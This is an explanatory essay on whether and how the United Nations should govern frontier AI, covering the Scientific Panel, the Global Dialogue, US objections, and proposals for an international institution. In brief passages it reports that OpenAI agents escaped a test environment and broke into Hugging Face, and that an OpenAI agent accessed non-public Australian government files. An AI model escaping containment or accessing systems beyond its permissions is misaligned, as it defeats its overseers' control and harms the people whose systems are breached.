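# A United Nations regime for advanced AI and the conditions for United States participation

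## What the United Nations can do about AI, and what taking part means

The 193 member states of the United Nations (UN) disagree about whether it should govern advanced AI, also called frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the agents built on them. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts and a yearly forum for governments, neither of which can regulate AI. China and many developing countries want the UN to have a central role. The United States, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, objects even to the two existing bodies. Some people want the United States and China to reach an agreement with each other first, while others want the remaining countries to go ahead without the United States.

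The dispute is about a regime, meaning a lasting set of rules that states accept on one subject, with bodies to apply them. The usual comparison is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which has a 1968 treaty and inspectors who check that civil nuclear material stays in civil use. The inspectors' agency can report breaches to the UN Security Council. The UN's work on AI has so far consisted of meetings and reports.

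### Why American participation matters

UN rules bind states, which must then apply them to the companies and machines on their own territory. The reach of a regime for advanced AI therefore depends on whether the few states that have those companies and machines take part. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, cites figures from the UN panel's first report showing that the United States accounts for roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China for 15 per cent. A regime that included only those two countries would cover about nine-tenths of that computing power, while one that included every country except the United States would cover about a quarter. The figures leave out smaller machines, so they are a better guide to who can train a new frontier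 model than to who can run an existing one.

The developers are mostly American too. When France invited AI executives to lunch with the G7 leaders in June 2026, the established firms on the list were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and Mistral AI. Mistral is French. The others are based in the United States, except Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by Google's American parent company.

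Chips are the part of the AI supply chain that the United States does not control alone. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the processors used to train large models, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines from ASML, in the Netherlands. The United States has been organising these suppliers outside the UN through Pax Silica, an initiative on semiconductors, AI and rare earths that the State Department launched in December 2025. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including the Netherlands, and Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement.

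### The UN's instruments, in order of force

Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly. Under Article 18 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, a resolution needs a simple majority of the members present and voting, not counting abstentions, or two-thirds on questions classed as important, such as the budget or recommendations on peace and security. The Assembly adopts many resolutions by consensus, which means that the chair asks whether anyone wants a vote and nobody does. Consensus is a fairly weak sign of support, because it shows only that no state cared enough to force a vote. A state that dislikes the text can let it pass and explain its reservations afterwards.

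A General Assembly resolution about how states should handle AI is a recommendation. The Assembly can bind members only on the UN's internal matters, where it creates bodies, appoints people to them and divides up the costs. Its recommendations can still lead to a treaty. In 2013, after a negotiating conference on the arms trade failed to reach consensus, the Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote and opened it to the states that wanted to join.

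The Security Council has 15 members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A resolution on anything beyond procedure passes if at least nine members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it. A permanent member can abstain without blocking it. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members must carry out the Council's decisions. A paragraph of a resolution is normally binding if the Council "decides" something in it, but not if the Council only "calls upon" or "urges" states to act. The Council has occasionally used binding decisions to legislate for the whole world, most clearly in Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges every state to pass laws against non-state groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

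The Council could legally adopt such a resolution on advanced AI if it judged the technology a threat to international peace, but either the United States or China could veto it. At a Council meeting in September 2026, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China's called for limits and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation who worked on the UN's 2024 digital agreement, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that the Council has followed the UN's other discussions of AI rather than led them.

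A treaty can be as strict as its parties like, but it binds only them. Diplomats negotiate a text, governments sign it, and each state then ratifies it by its own procedure, which in the United States usually means submitting it to the Senate. A state that has signed but not ratified must only refrain from defeating the treaty's purpose, and it can end that duty by announcing that it will not join. The United States did this with the Arms Trade Treaty. It voted for the text and signed it in 2013, never ratified it, and told the UN in 2019 that it did not intend to become a party.

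Negotiations can also stall. The UN's oldest talks on AI concern lethal autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human decision. As Dwan recounts, an expert reporting to the Human Rights Council raised the problem in 2013, and states took it up the following year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The parties to that treaty, which is about four decades old, work by consensus, and they still have no binding text on these weapons. In November 2026, the Russian news site 72news.ru reported in *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* that UN discussion of regulating AI weapons had been delayed until 2028.

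The UN's specialised and related agencies have their own founding treaties, members and budgets, and their powers differ widely. UNESCO, the education and culture agency, issued non-binding principles on the ethics of AI in 2021. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) works on technical standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the model that people have in mind when they propose inspections for AI. Its inspectors enter nuclear sites under a safeguards agreement with the state concerned. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to conclude such agreements. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises have no such duty, and the United States, one of the five, voluntarily admits inspectors to civil sites on a list that it draws up itself. If the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its agreement,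 it reports the matter to the Security Council, where the veto applies again. An IAEA inspector's powers therefore all depend on agreements that governments have signed. Several proposals envisage a new agency for AI, and its powers would depend on such agreements too.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that included a promise to set up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. It did so on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote.

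American diplomats could have forced a vote. At the same meeting they called for one on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost by 114 to 1 with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. So they were willing to stand alone that morning, but they let the AI resolution through without a vote. In February 2026 they did ask for a vote on the Panel's membership, and only Paraguay joined them in voting against it.

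The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff may not serve, and every member must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General recommended the current members, and the Assembly appointed them for a term that runs to February 2029. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* puts the number of candidates at more than 2,600. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The Panel synthesises existing research in one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may also issue shorter briefs. It has no power to demand data from developers or to test models.

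The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for at most two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside other UN conferences. Governments, companies, academics and civil society discuss subjects including safe and trustworthy systems, open-source software, human rights and the gap in AI capacity between rich and poor countries. At the end, the two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary. It is not binding, and no government has to agree to it.

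The Panel and the Dialogue must both stay out of military AI. That limit is awkward for general-purpose models, as Secretary-General António Guterres admitted in Geneva when he told delegates that the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Funding is also limited. The UN secretariat has to support both bodies out of existing resources, and the Assembly could only encourage states, companies and foundations to fund anything more.

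Unlike the first Dialogue, the second, in New York in May 2027, requires its co-chairs to hold consultations among governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may decide whether and how the two bodies continue. The understandings would fall well short of rules, but they would be the first common wording on AI governance that governments have to agree through the Dialogue.

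### What the first session produced

The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, reports nearly 170 states and more than 4,200 participants. Governments with no AI industry could speak at the session on the same footing as those with one.

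The Panel presented a preliminary report. According to Tanner and colleagues, it found among other things that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies, saying this would politicise the evidence. The delegations adopted no rules either. The Dialogue's co-chairs recorded four areas of "emerging convergence", listed on the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page: AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity as well as gain access; divides in computing power, data and skills persist and need investment; human rights, and children above all, need protection throughout a system's life; and no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Few if any governments would reject all four, and none of the four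 requires developers of frontier models to do anything differently.

In the consultations before the meeting, which drew about 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first; most other groups put safety first. An EJIL: Talk! analysis of the statements made in Geneva found a similar pattern. Universal access to AI technology was the only recurring theme that, in its assessment, could yield commitments, and it found very little about a forum that might keep AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security. The membership mainly wants a share of the technology, which complicates hopes that the Dialogue will grow into a regime for the most dangerous systems. When Dwan worked on the Compact, developing countries suspected that "safety" was a pretext for denying them access, but she now finds more agreement that risk needs discussing.

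Countries found it harder to agree on wording in the autumn. In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions and includes every UN member, approved a Russian draft about supporting the Panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, according to 72news.ru, which reports 42 abstentions; EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. The European Union also objected, saying the text tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Japan, Norway and Switzerland voted against. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. The full Assembly is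 due to consider the draft in December. If the Assembly adopts it, the draft will be a recommendation and will give the Panel and the Dialogue no new power over developers.

### The steps of participation

A government can take part in any of this to very different degrees, and people who call for American participation often do not say which degree they mean. The table lists six, from lightest to heaviest.

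| Step | What a state takes on | The United States in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attend | No obligation | Sent an adviser to the Geneva session |
| Join consensus or vote in favour | Political support for a recommendation | Let the founding resolution pass in 2025; voted against the Panel's members and criticised the Russian draft in 2026 |
| Fund | Dues or voluntary gifts | Owes general UN dues; the two AI bodies have no dues of their own |
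| Sign a treaty | A duty not to defeat its purpose before deciding whether to join | No UN treaty on advanced AI exists |
| Ratify | The treaty's full obligations | Nothing to ratify |
| Admit inspectors | Outside access to sites, records or systems | No UN inspectors for AI exist |

On AI, the United States is on the first step, but its participation is low-level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for it in Geneva, and Tanner and colleagues describe the American presence as "working level". On the second step, it has moved backwards. In July 2024 it supported a Chinese-proposed Assembly resolution on AI, according to the headline of Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. It stayed silent while the Panel and the Dialogue were created in August 2025, but by February 2026 it was calling for votes.

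Funding is less optional than the other steps. The United States owes 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget, the largest share of any state, and that budget pays for the secretariat staff who help the Panel and the Dialogue. The United States can withhold money, as it has over other UN activities. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a state loses its General Assembly vote only once its arrears reach two full years of contributions.

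States do not have to take the steps in order. The United States signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996 and the Senate rejected it in 1999, but American governments kept helping to fund the treaty's monitoring network and hosting some of its stations. The United States could similarly fund technical work on AI, or lend experts to it, while refusing any treaty. It could also sign a treaty without inspections.

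Inspection is the furthest from current American practice, both at home and abroad. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. UN inspectors with a right of entry would therefore have more power over American developers than the order gives the US government.

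## The United States government's case against UN governance

The Trump administration objects even to UN work on AI that involves no inspections. Its officials have opposed the Scientific Panel, which writes reports, and the Global Dialogue, which meets for two days a year, because they fear that international discussion will gradually turn into regulation. They cite national sovereignty, doubts about the UN's competence, the race with China, the risk of political control and the needs of innovation. On the whole, these arguments are stronger against a hypothetical global regulator than against the two existing bodies.

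### The statements, September 2025 to November 2026

At a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". Four weeks earlier, American diplomats had allowed the Panel and the Dialogue to be approved without a vote. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Kratsios also described social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" as ideological fixations. He said, however, that improper use of AI could erode deterrence and reinforce "systems of political control". The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, noticed a change of tone from earlier American statements. That autumn the United States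 also told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that efforts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive", but offered to engage with individual countries.

In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, after the United States requested a recorded vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour (Star Tribune, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*). Kratsios gave the fullest account of the American policy the same month at a summit in New Delhi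 (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence" (SI), because "artificial" made it sound fake, and he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. Outlets differ slightly on his words, and Stan (2026), in *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'*, could find no official transcript that day. Kratsios repeated the rejection at the Security Council on 23 September and added that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance", according to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026).

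On 19 November, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". Hürriyet Daily News (2026) also quotes him as calling the technology "almost completely good", with some "bad elements" that need careful management. So the US position hardly changed in fourteen months, even after AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

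### Sovereignty and voters

"The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," Kratsios told the Council in September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He advised other governments to do the same for their own people. Americans who dislike a federal rule can help to vote out the politicians behind it, but they have no such vote over the board of an international agency. In the General Assembly, countries with no AI developers could outvote the country that has most of them. *Kratsios On AI*, from the Lexington Institute, a think tank in Virginia, welcomed the 2025 speech on these grounds, as a message that the UN will not dictate American policy.

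The UN cannot dictate AI policy to the United States, which can veto any binding Security Council decision and stay out of any treaty. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, made a similar point in 2025, saying that regulation stays with sovereign states, as reported in NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. If the Senate approved a treaty on AI, the American people's representatives would have made that decision. Concern for sovereignty is therefore a good reason to refuse bad terms, but not every treaty.

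The government's argument also does not address people abroad. Kratsios said in New Delhi that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, more than three-quarters of them outside the United States. Those foreign users cannot vote out American legislators. Their governments can regulate what American companies sell at home, but have little say over how those companies train and test models in California. On the day of the 2026 Council meeting, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files, according to The Indian Express. Australia can make such an intrusion a crime, but it would need American help to inspect the developer.

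The administration offers foreign governments what Kratsios calls "AI sovereignty". These governments would buy American chips, data centres and models, run them under local control and add their own companies' products. American development banks would help with the financing, and a new branch of the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers. A country that accepted would have more control over the AI it uses, but not over an agent that gets into its systems from somewhere else.

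### Mandate, expertise and speed

When American diplomats question the UN's "competence", they mean its legal authority as well as its skill. In February, the delegate told the organisation to keep to its "core missions", which she listed as peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance. This is weak as a legal objection to the Panel. Article 13 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly start studies and make recommendations on economic, social and other cooperation, which easily covers a panel that summarises research.

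The objection has more force against the Security Council, whose job is peace and security. Russia raised it too at the 2025 debate, where its delegate said he found it hard to see how AI in general fell within the Council's mandate and complained that Western states had too many of the seats. Security Council Report (2026), by an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, calls the Council's engagement with cyber issues and AI "limited, fragmented, and politically contested", but also concludes that the Council should not ignore them. The Council's mandate would plausibly cover AI-assisted attacks on another country's power grid, but it would not cover the licensing of chatbots.

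On expertise, Kratsios told the Council in 2026, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." This is a fair warning about a regulator run by diplomats, but it is also the best argument for the Scientific Panel, whose members the United States voted against. The American delegate objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", which leaves open whether a different membership or mandate would satisfy her government.

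Slowness is probably the UN's worst handicap, though American officials complain more often about bureaucracy. At the pace the Panel reports, the software tasks that AI agents can handle could double in size two or three times between consecutive sessions of the Dialogue. Detailed technical rules that needed the consent of 193 governments would be out of date by the time they were adopted.

Treaties can be designed to avoid this delay. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, to which the United States belongs, a large majority of the parties can speed up the phase-out of a listed ozone-depleting chemical without any state having to ratify the change. An AI regime that worked this way would be faster, but it would give up some of the national consent that Kratsios is defending. The administration objects to the UN both for being slow and for threatening sovereignty, and most ways of making it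 faster would strengthen the objection about sovereignty.

### The lead over China

Trump presented AI to the General Assembly as a race that one country will win, and claimed the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". The American delegate in February warned the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide the economic and strategic competition of this century. On this view, any rule that slows American companies helps China, which may not obey it.

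Whether a treaty would erode the American lead over China depends on its rules. If it capped the capability of new models, the United States would reach the cap first and have to wait while China caught up. The United States would lose its lead even if China kept every promise, and would fall behind if China cheated without being caught. A duty to report serious incidents, or to test models for help with biological weapons before release, would burden both countries roughly equally and leave their relative positions unchanged. Common security standards might even protect the American lead by making models harder to steal. Kratsios mostly criticizes pauses and constraints on development, where the worry about the race is justified.

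Some independent American critics draw a similar distinction. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued in a 2023 study that a global regulatory authority for AI would be unwise and unlikely to work, and that calls for a pause were futile because states would not give up capabilities their adversaries were developing. He still wanted governments to communicate continuously and thought some international agreements on malicious uses could help. The Lexington Institute's commentary is more triumphant, crediting Kratsios with the message that the United States will lead the world in AI permanently.

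The race with China is also a reason for the United States to keep taking part in UN talks on AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims to "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". More states have sided with the United States when it objected to particular wording than when it objected to a whole institution. Only Paraguay joined it in voting against the Panel's members, while 56 other states joined it in voting against the Russian draft in November, though each had its own reasons. The United States lost both votes, but the second was close enough that patient diplomacy might have changed the result.

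### Censorship and political control

Kratsios told the Council in 2025 that overregulation raises the danger of AI being used "for tyranny and conquest". In New Delhi he said that international efforts to centralise the management of AI in the name of safety bring "tyrannical control" closer. The Action Plan objected that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

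The US case has some merit. China, which regulates algorithms and training data at home, does not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). At the 2025 debate, its vice foreign minister asked for the UN to play a "central role". In the same speech, he called on countries to stop severing supply chains and to remove "artificially imposed technological barriers", Beijing's term for American export controls on advanced chips. A regime on those terms would target export controls, one of Washington's main instruments against China, without restricting Chinese censorship.

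Secretary-General Guterres's plans would worry an American free-speech advocate, as would those of authoritarian governments. At that meeting he listed "information integrity" among his four priorities and asked for systematic safeguards to stop AI systems spreading disinformation, which would require someone to decide what counts as disinformation. Algeria's foreign minister proposed the UN's new cybercrime convention as a legal basis for states' sovereignty over their data. The convention began as a Russian initiative, and human rights organisations had opposed it because of the surveillance powers it gives to governments.

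The Panel is a poor example of capture, though. Ukraine objected to one of its 40 members, a Russian nominee who, according to the Ukrainian delegate, manages a leading state-owned bank. But the Panel cannot give anyone instructions, and the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada all welcomed it despite having similar worries about censorship.

The American objection about censorship would be weaker against a future regime with a narrower scope. Governments could agree to test whether a model helps people make nerve agents or break into computer networks without taking a view on what it says about elections or Taiwan. A treaty that also covered disinformation, "ethical norms" and cultural values would give censors many grounds for restricting what models say.

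### Innovation

In New Delhi, Kratsios warned against repeating the history of nuclear power, which he described as a foundation for abundance that the world had "abandoned and left unrealized". He said that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

Nuclear power is an awkward example for Kratsios because international oversight did not hold it back. Under its founding statute, the International Atomic Energy Agency must spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy as well as inspect. The industry lost ground largely because of high costs, national regulation and public alarm after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Anyone who wants AI to avoid a similar decline therefore has reason to worry about accidents too. Kratsios partly concedes this. He named lack of trust as one of the two main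 obstacles to AI adoption in the United States, and said that policies to safeguard the public were necessary to earn that trust. He disagrees with the UN about who should write those policies and how far they should go.

Developing countries, on whose behalf he made part of the argument, see it differently. Uruguay, speaking in February for the Group of 77 and China, the UN's large bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had asked for a vote. The group wanted "comprehensive international frameworks" to guarantee those countries a fair part in governing AI. Its members might still prefer cheap American technology to a set of rules if they had to choose, but the UN's present arrangements don't make them choose.

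### The alternative at home

If Americans are to govern AI themselves, how they do it matters. According to The Indian Express, Trump has argued that the United States needs no new rules specific to AI. In New Delhi, Kratsios described a national framework that would protect children, intellectual property, workers and communities and prevent censorship. He did not mention dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

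The administration's main answer to those risks came on 29 September 2026, six days after his second speech to the Council. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control:

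- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for unintended access to other people's systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- a committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

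The Accord covers the right subjects. Its promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" addresses what had happened to Hugging Face and the Australian government that summer. It also includes an outside audit, which is more than some developers had accepted before.

The Accord's weakness is enforcement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, and that the companies will work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. Trump called the document "morally binding", but IANS, an Indian news agency, reports that it creates no enforceable federal requirement. Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation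 work?* (2026) argues that the Accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to back it. The signatories allowed for this in the text, which says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Until Congress does so, the sovereignty argument is incomplete. Kratsios asked the world to trust rules made by the American people's elected representatives, but six companies and the president then signed a one-page promise that no court can enforce. None of the four layers gives a foreign government a report, a warning or a right to complain. Axios (2025) had warned a year earlier that if an AI disaster happens, the United States may not belong to any global agreement on how to deal with it.

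### What the statements leave open

Taken literally, the officials' statements reject a global regulator, centralised control by an international body, new global governance structures and any pause in development. That rules out a UN agency that licenses models or inspects American data centres. It also rules out a binding Security Council resolution, which the United States would veto, and almost certainly any treaty that gave a UN body power over American companies. Trump's phrase in Shenzhen, "any form of globalist regulation", is broader, and he could use it to reject nearly anything he disliked.

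The same officials accept some international cooperation on AI. Kratsios told the Council in 2026 that it and similar bodies should share best practices and help countries to build domestic capacity. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in June that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he was open to working more closely with other countries on certain technological and cyber threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*. In September the administration agreed with China to hold a dialogue on SI and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other, so Trump's objection to "globalist" arrangements evidently does not extend to talks with Beijing.

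The United States also still works inside the UN on computer security. At the Assembly's 2025 session, American diplomats joined the consensus on a resolution on the subject, and the United States' *Explanation of vote* recognised the significance of the permanent UN forum that was taking over those talks. Their one condition was that the forum add no "exorbitant costs" to the UN budget. Computer security involves sovereignty and great-power rivalry as much as AI does, so the United States seems willing to tolerate an inexpensive forum with no power over companies. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* identifies an opening for Council members to monitor AI's effects on security "without wading into the politics of jurisdiction".

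The United States could therefore attend meetings, take part in technical exchanges and vote for modest texts without contradicting what its officials have said. An agreement under which each government made and enforced its own rules might also be compatible with their statements, since it would set up no central regulator. The audits in the Accord could supply part of the evidence that other governments would want. No official has proposed such an agreement, and it would have to look quite unlike "governance" for a president to support it publicly.

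Kratsios's warning about "drift" makes even US attendance conditional. When governments negotiate the Dialogue's "common understandings" in 2027, American diplomats will have to decide whether the negotiations count as sharing best practice or as the start of the UN governance they have promised to prevent.

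## The case for a UN regime

Supporters of a UN regime argue that advanced AI can harm people in countries that have no say in how developers build it. They want rules that every state helps to write, and only the UN has the membership to provide them. Proposals range from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which would require little of the United States, to a treaty that would stop American companies from training new frontier models. Supporters also disagree about what a regime is for, and many of the governments that want the UN at the centre care more about getting the technology than about limiting it.

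### Risks that cross borders

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, told the Security Council in September 2026 that AI was a threat that none of its members "can contain alone", Arab News reports. Someone who wants help making a pathogen can query a model from another continent, and the pathogen would spread wherever the developer was based. Common rules would remove a government's reason to wait for others to act first, which is that imposing costly precautions on its own developers puts them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals.

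This supports an international agreement, but not necessarily a universal one. The United States and China have most of the relevant computing power, so they could deal with most of the danger from new frontier models on their own. The case for including other countries gets stronger over time. Developers could move to a country outside the agreement, as shipowners register vessels in countries with lenient rules. And once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and try to remove its safeguards, so police and regulators everywhere have to work on preventing misuse.

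### The 118 states outside

In October 2023 Secretary-General Guterres announced an advisory body of 39 experts on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined membership of seven prominent initiatives outside the UN: the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, a G7 statement, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, the declarations from the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, and the drafting of a Council of Europe convention. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the global South, were party to none of the initiatives, while seven countries were party to all of them. The first figure is better evidence of exclusion, because one of the initiatives was the G7's own and so no more than seven countries could have been party to all of them.

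Exclusion has so far done these countries fairly little harm, since most of the seven initiatives produced only non-binding texts. It would harm them more if the members' standards became conditions for buying chips or selling software, because these countries would have to follow rules they had no part in writing.

The UN gives every state a seat, but this is an imperfect source of legitimacy. Tuvalu has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, and many member governments do not answer to their own people. Supporters can reply that the alternatives represent even fewer people. The Elders, a group of former leaders, object to treating AI as a race between a handful of countries or companies and call for a more inclusive global dialogue.

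### The Panel's brief and the Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, as leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly, the Scientific Panel issued its first thematic brief. In a response titled *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against dangerous AI, quotes the Panel's warning that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the breach of Hugging Face in July (Aguirre, 2026). The Panel took about ten weeks to respond to the breach, far less than its yearly reporting cycle. Guterres welcomed the brief and invited experts at frontier laboratories and safety institutes to contribute to the Panel's work, though they can decline.

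On the same day, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It has three demands:

- companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks;
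- governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give all regions access to expertise and trusted evaluation;
- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The original list has 22 names. Twenty-one are leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries (Finland's president and prime minister both signed), and the other is European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Many news reports wrongly said that 22 countries had signed. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and the Netherlands, as well as Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France are missing (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for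 global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026), and so are Japan, India and South Korea. France's absence is odd because it convened the Security Council's meeting on AI two days later.

The Call commits its signatories to very little. It creates no agency and defines no thresholds, and it asks companies for "mandatory" testing, which only a legislature could require. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that Stubb told Politico he would personally like a body within the UN similar to the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, but deliberately left the form open so that doubts about the UN would not obstruct the initiative. He hoped that the United States and China would eventually join, and the organisers chose not to ask for any pause or slowdown in development.

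Støre also compared the proposed institution to the IAEA (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). But he told Politico that the G7 and the G20 could be more focused forums than the UN. So the two leaders behind the best-known proposal for a UN institution do not insist on the UN. In Paris in November, Finland joined other governments and several AI companies in a declaration made outside the UN. They pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings of serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026).

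### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the Council's meeting, where three chief executives spoke. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that misuse of AI models and loss of control over them were serious enough to concern the Council. According to dpa-AFX (2026), he suggested narrow agreements that every member state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons; evaluation systems that keep pace with AI development; and common global standards for testing models for both dangers.

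Sam Altman of OpenAI said the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone" and asked rival countries to cooperate. He wanted "governments accountable to the people they serve" to make those decisions, which would exclude many UN members. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was the victim in July, asked for stronger standards for disclosing incidents. He was less worried about powerful AI itself than about a few companies and countries controlling it, and he warned against making policy out of fear. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) summed up the executives' message as "please control the AI technology we created", but their suggestions stopped well short of a UN regulator.

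Governments were also divided. Barrot compared AI to the atom and said the international community "must now regulate" it. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, agreed that preventing a disaster could not be left to companies, but planned to pursue a single set of global standards through the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, emphasised every country's freedom to choose its AI technology. He recommended open-source models and condemned "cliques" that force countries to take sides.

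Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for coordination but thought them inadequate. He asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, to make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and to halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He also wanted countries to bar companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from their markets. Governments could do most of this under national law, without waiting for the UN.

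### A framework convention

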